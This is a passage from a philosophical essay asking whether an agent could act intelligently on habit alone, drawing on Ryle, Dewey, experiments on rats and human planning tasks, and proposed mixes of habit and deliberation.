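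Var(a + b) = Var(a) + Var(b) + 2 Cov(a, b).

Suppose two fingers press together, and the force of each has a variance of 1. If the forces vary independently, their covariance is 0 and the total force has a variance of 2. If one finger tends to ease off when the other presses harder, so that the covariance is −0.9, the variance of the total is only 0.2, a tenth as much, even though each finger varies as much as before. Noise alone wouldn't produce this pattern, so something in the body is correcting the movement as it happens.

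Ryle could have classed blacksmiths' hammering with marksmanship, as a skill rather than a habit. Huffermann replies that later studies found variable solutions in other tasks too, even after extensive practice. These findings refute the idea that habits are exact copies, though perhaps no one meant it literally. But the variation is in how the body carries out an action, and critics of habit usually object to which action the habit produces. Anna never takes quite the same steps twice, but she still turns left out of habit on the day she means to visit her sister. The greylag goose also steers her egg from side to side, while the pull itself continues regardless of what happens to the egg.

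Huffermann anticipates the objection that this much variety isn't enough for intelligence, and thinks that drawing such a line would be arbitrary. But outcome devaluation provides a non-arbitrary line, which is whether the agent stops an action when it no longer wants the result. A habit can pass every test of flexible movement and still persist after the agent stops wanting its result.

Dewey's account has the opposite problem, since it covers too much. He says that concrete habits do all the imagining, judging and reasoning that anyone does. If so, Beth's comparison of the two routes is also habit, and habits explain an intelligent agent only because Dewey has widened the meaning of "habit" to include deliberation. Pollard's definition avoids this problem because it excludes deliberation.

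A fair test of the habit-only theory should therefore keep to the narrower meaning but be generous otherwise. The agent can correct its movements as it makes them, remember things, learn from results, and have habits of attention as well as of action, but it can't compare options before acting. It would have to manage four things that seem to call for deliberation.

### Unfamiliar situations

The best reason to think an agent with only habits could handle an unfamiliar situation is that few situations are new in every part. A person in a strange kitchen can rely on her ordinary habits with taps and drawers. Chess networks play well in positions that never appeared in their training data. When no other habit fits, the agent can still have habits to fall back on, such as slowing down, copying someone else or trying something small.

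These answers are inadequate when a new situation looks familiar but requires a different response. The road out of Calais looks much like the road into Dover, so a British driver's habits put her on the wrong side. Copying other cars would correct her if there were any on the road. She would eventually learn by trial and error, but her first error could kill her. If she thinks on the ferry about what will happen at the port, she can work out that she needs to drive on the right, without relying on luck or other traffic.

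### Conflicts between habits

Two habits can call for different actions at the same moment, and an agent is unlikely to have a separate rule for every pair. It doesn't need one if each habit has a strength and the agent follows the strongest, as with Minsky's ranked rules. If the strengths depend on past rewards, the strongest habit will often be the one worth following. When two habits conflict regularly, the agent can also learn from the results which one to follow.

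When two habits conflict, their strengths may come from separate histories. Suppose a nurse always answers her phone at once and always finishes counting tablets before doing anything else. If the phone rings in the middle of a count, which habit wins depends on how often she has practised each and how well it has worked. Who might be calling and how dangerous a miscount of this particular drug would be affect the outcome only if those details helped to form the habits. Someone who pictures both missing the call and miscounting can take the details into account the first time they matter.

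### Changes of goal

A habit can respond to a change of goal if the goal is part of its cue. Anna could acquire a second habit, "at the exit, on the way to my sister's, turn right", which the thought of her sister would trigger. But twenty goals in a thousand situations could require 20,000 habits, and she would have none for a new goal. Regularities reduce the number, as they do for any rule table, but only if she has already learned them.

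After moderate training to press a lever for food pellets, a rat presses less once it associates the pellets with nausea, even though pressing has never led to anything unpleasant. A rule of pressing the lever when hungry can't explain this, because the rat can be as hungry as before.

A defender of habits can say that the lever reminds the rat of the pellet, that this thought now disgusts it, and that the disgust inhibits the press. This could well be what happens, and it doesn't require the rat to compare options. But the rat is still looking ahead, because a response simply stored during training could not have changed before the next press.

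### Routines that fail

A habit-only agent can notice that a routine is failing only if failure itself is a cue. A simple rule such as "if you have done the same thing three times without success, try something else" would free the digger wasp from her loop. An agent that learns by stored values already computes a signal of this kind, the difference between the actual and predicted results. People can also train themselves to treat the feeling that a project is making no progress as a cue to stop.

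Such cues don't reveal when a routine works, but works badly. Before the strike on the London Underground, the commuters who later changed their routes had been getting to work every day, so nothing prompted them to reconsider. People can discover that a route is poor only by comparing it with an alternative, either by thinking about one or by trying one, as the strike forced commuters to do.

Deliberation does not guarantee that an agent will correct its bad habits either. A person who reviews her routines every month can come to do the review by rote and never change anything. Requiring a further check to make sure each check was working would lead to a regress like Ryle's, so an agent must at some point rely on a check that it has not verified.

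An agent that acts only from habit is still logically possible. Block's conversation machine also compares no options when it replies, and it would do well until its stored replies ran out. But both need a response to exist before the situation that calls for it, and a varied life doesn't provide enough practice to form a habit for every situation.

### Mixing habit and deliberation

Deliberation might itself be a habit. On this account, imagining an outcome is a learned act, like pressing a lever. A cue triggers it, and people learn to repeat it where it has helped them before. For example, Beth stops at the station exit, imagines taking the bus and then the tram, and chooses the better one, because comparing options at stations has worked well for her. She follows the same routine every morning, but what she imagines and decides depends on the station's notices.

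This stops Ryle's regress, because nobody has to deliberate about whether to start deliberating. It also fits the Sokoban network of Bush and colleagues, which learned to plan from rewards alone.

 

The account also predicts that people will sometimes fail to think when thinking would help, because nothing prompts them to, and sometimes think when it is useless. People with strong travel habits do tend to look up less information, and people do seem to plan in the two-step task even when planning gains them almost nothing. But they may not have known that planning was useless, so this result is only weak support for the account.

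In 2015, Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris proposed that habit selects the goal and planning works out how to reach it. Planning for hundreds of possible goals and comparing the results would take too much computation. If habit selects one goal because it was rewarded in the past, the agent has to plan only for that one. Anna might head for coffee at ten o'clock out of habit, find the café shut and work out where else to go.

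Researchers tested whether habit can select goals by using a game with several actions. Each action usually led to one of two coloured screens, but any action could occasionally lead to a third screen. Suppose a player picks an action that normally leads to blue, lands on the third screen and wins. A planner should ignore the win, because every action was equally likely to lead there. A habit attached to the action would make the player repeat it. Players also became more likely to pick a different action that normally led to blue, as though the win had strengthened the goal of getting to blue.

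Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine put planning above habits instead. In their account, practice joins single actions into a sequence, which a plan can start but doesn't control step by step. Once Anna decides to go to work, she turns left, takes the stairs and reaches the platform without further decisions. Their evidence came from a version of the two-step task with a second choice in each room. After a win, people tended to repeat both choices as a pair, even when the first had taken them to a different room from last time. They made the second choice faster when they repeated the pair.

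A planner that evaluates only whole sequences of actions won't respond to a change in the value of something partway through one, which could explain why overtrained rats ignore devaluation. In 2014, Dezfouli, Nura Lingawi and Balleine reported that such behaviour can become sensitive to its outcome again if the reward is absent for long enough. They suggest that the sequence breaks up into single actions, which the planner can then evaluate. If they are right, an agent can return to deliberation after a failure without first deliberating about whether to do so.

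The two proposals predict different errors. If habit selects the goal, a person will find clever ways of getting something she no longer needs. If a plan starts a habitual sequence, she will want the right thing but carry out the wrong steps, like someone who sets off for the shops on a Saturday and ends up at the office. Both errors are familiar, and one person can make both.

### How far people are planners

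People can plan, but they disagree about how much of human life depends on planning. On one view, most of what looks like long-term planning consists of patterns of behaviour that people have picked up from others. A school-leaver compares universities because that is what people do at her age, or because she sees herself as the sort of person who goes. Someone can order a cake a week ahead because she has learned from others that ordered food arrives, without searching through a model of the world. Such patterns look purposeful because people copy those who succeed, so useful patterns have spread over many generations.

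One argument for this view is that a person who orders a cake must have copied the behaviour, because the taste of a cake that arrives a week later can't easily reinforce the act of ordering. But she could have learned to order in other ways. A confirmation message could become rewarding in itself, as the click before a dog's food does. Or she may have been told how bakeries work and worked out for herself that she should order, which would be planning. The rest of the case relies heavily on introspection, and people are poor at identifying how they reach decisions.

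On the contrary view, an agent is something that has explicit goals, and plans and acts to achieve them. Someone who follows her default behaviour without checking whether it serves her goals is not an agent while she does so. Supporters of this view can accept that people drift into routine and have to work to get out of it. But the definition leaves open how often people meet it. It is also oddly demanding, since by Ryle's regress even an ideal planner would depend on processes she hadn't planned.

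To tell planning from habit, a researcher could change a fact that affects only a late consequence of a choice and see whether the choice changes at once. Suppose some school-leavers learn that a popular course will lose its professional accreditation in its final year. Those planning for the profession should drop the course immediately, while those acting out of habit should keep applying until friends or teachers start to treat it differently. The researcher would have to check that everyone understood the news and still wanted the profession. Otherwise, continuing to apply would be poor evidence of habit, just as pressing a key for a snack is poor evidence of habit when the person still likes the snack.

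A second test would use a problem for which no custom exists, with several steps that can't be undone and nobody to copy. If more people succeeded on their first attempt than luck would allow, their success would be hard to explain by patterns of action alone. It could still depend on patterns of thinking. Schools and families teach people to list their options, draw up budgets and ask what might go wrong. A person who does these things because she was brought up to is following a socially learned pattern, but she is also deliberating, because the pattern consists of comparing options.
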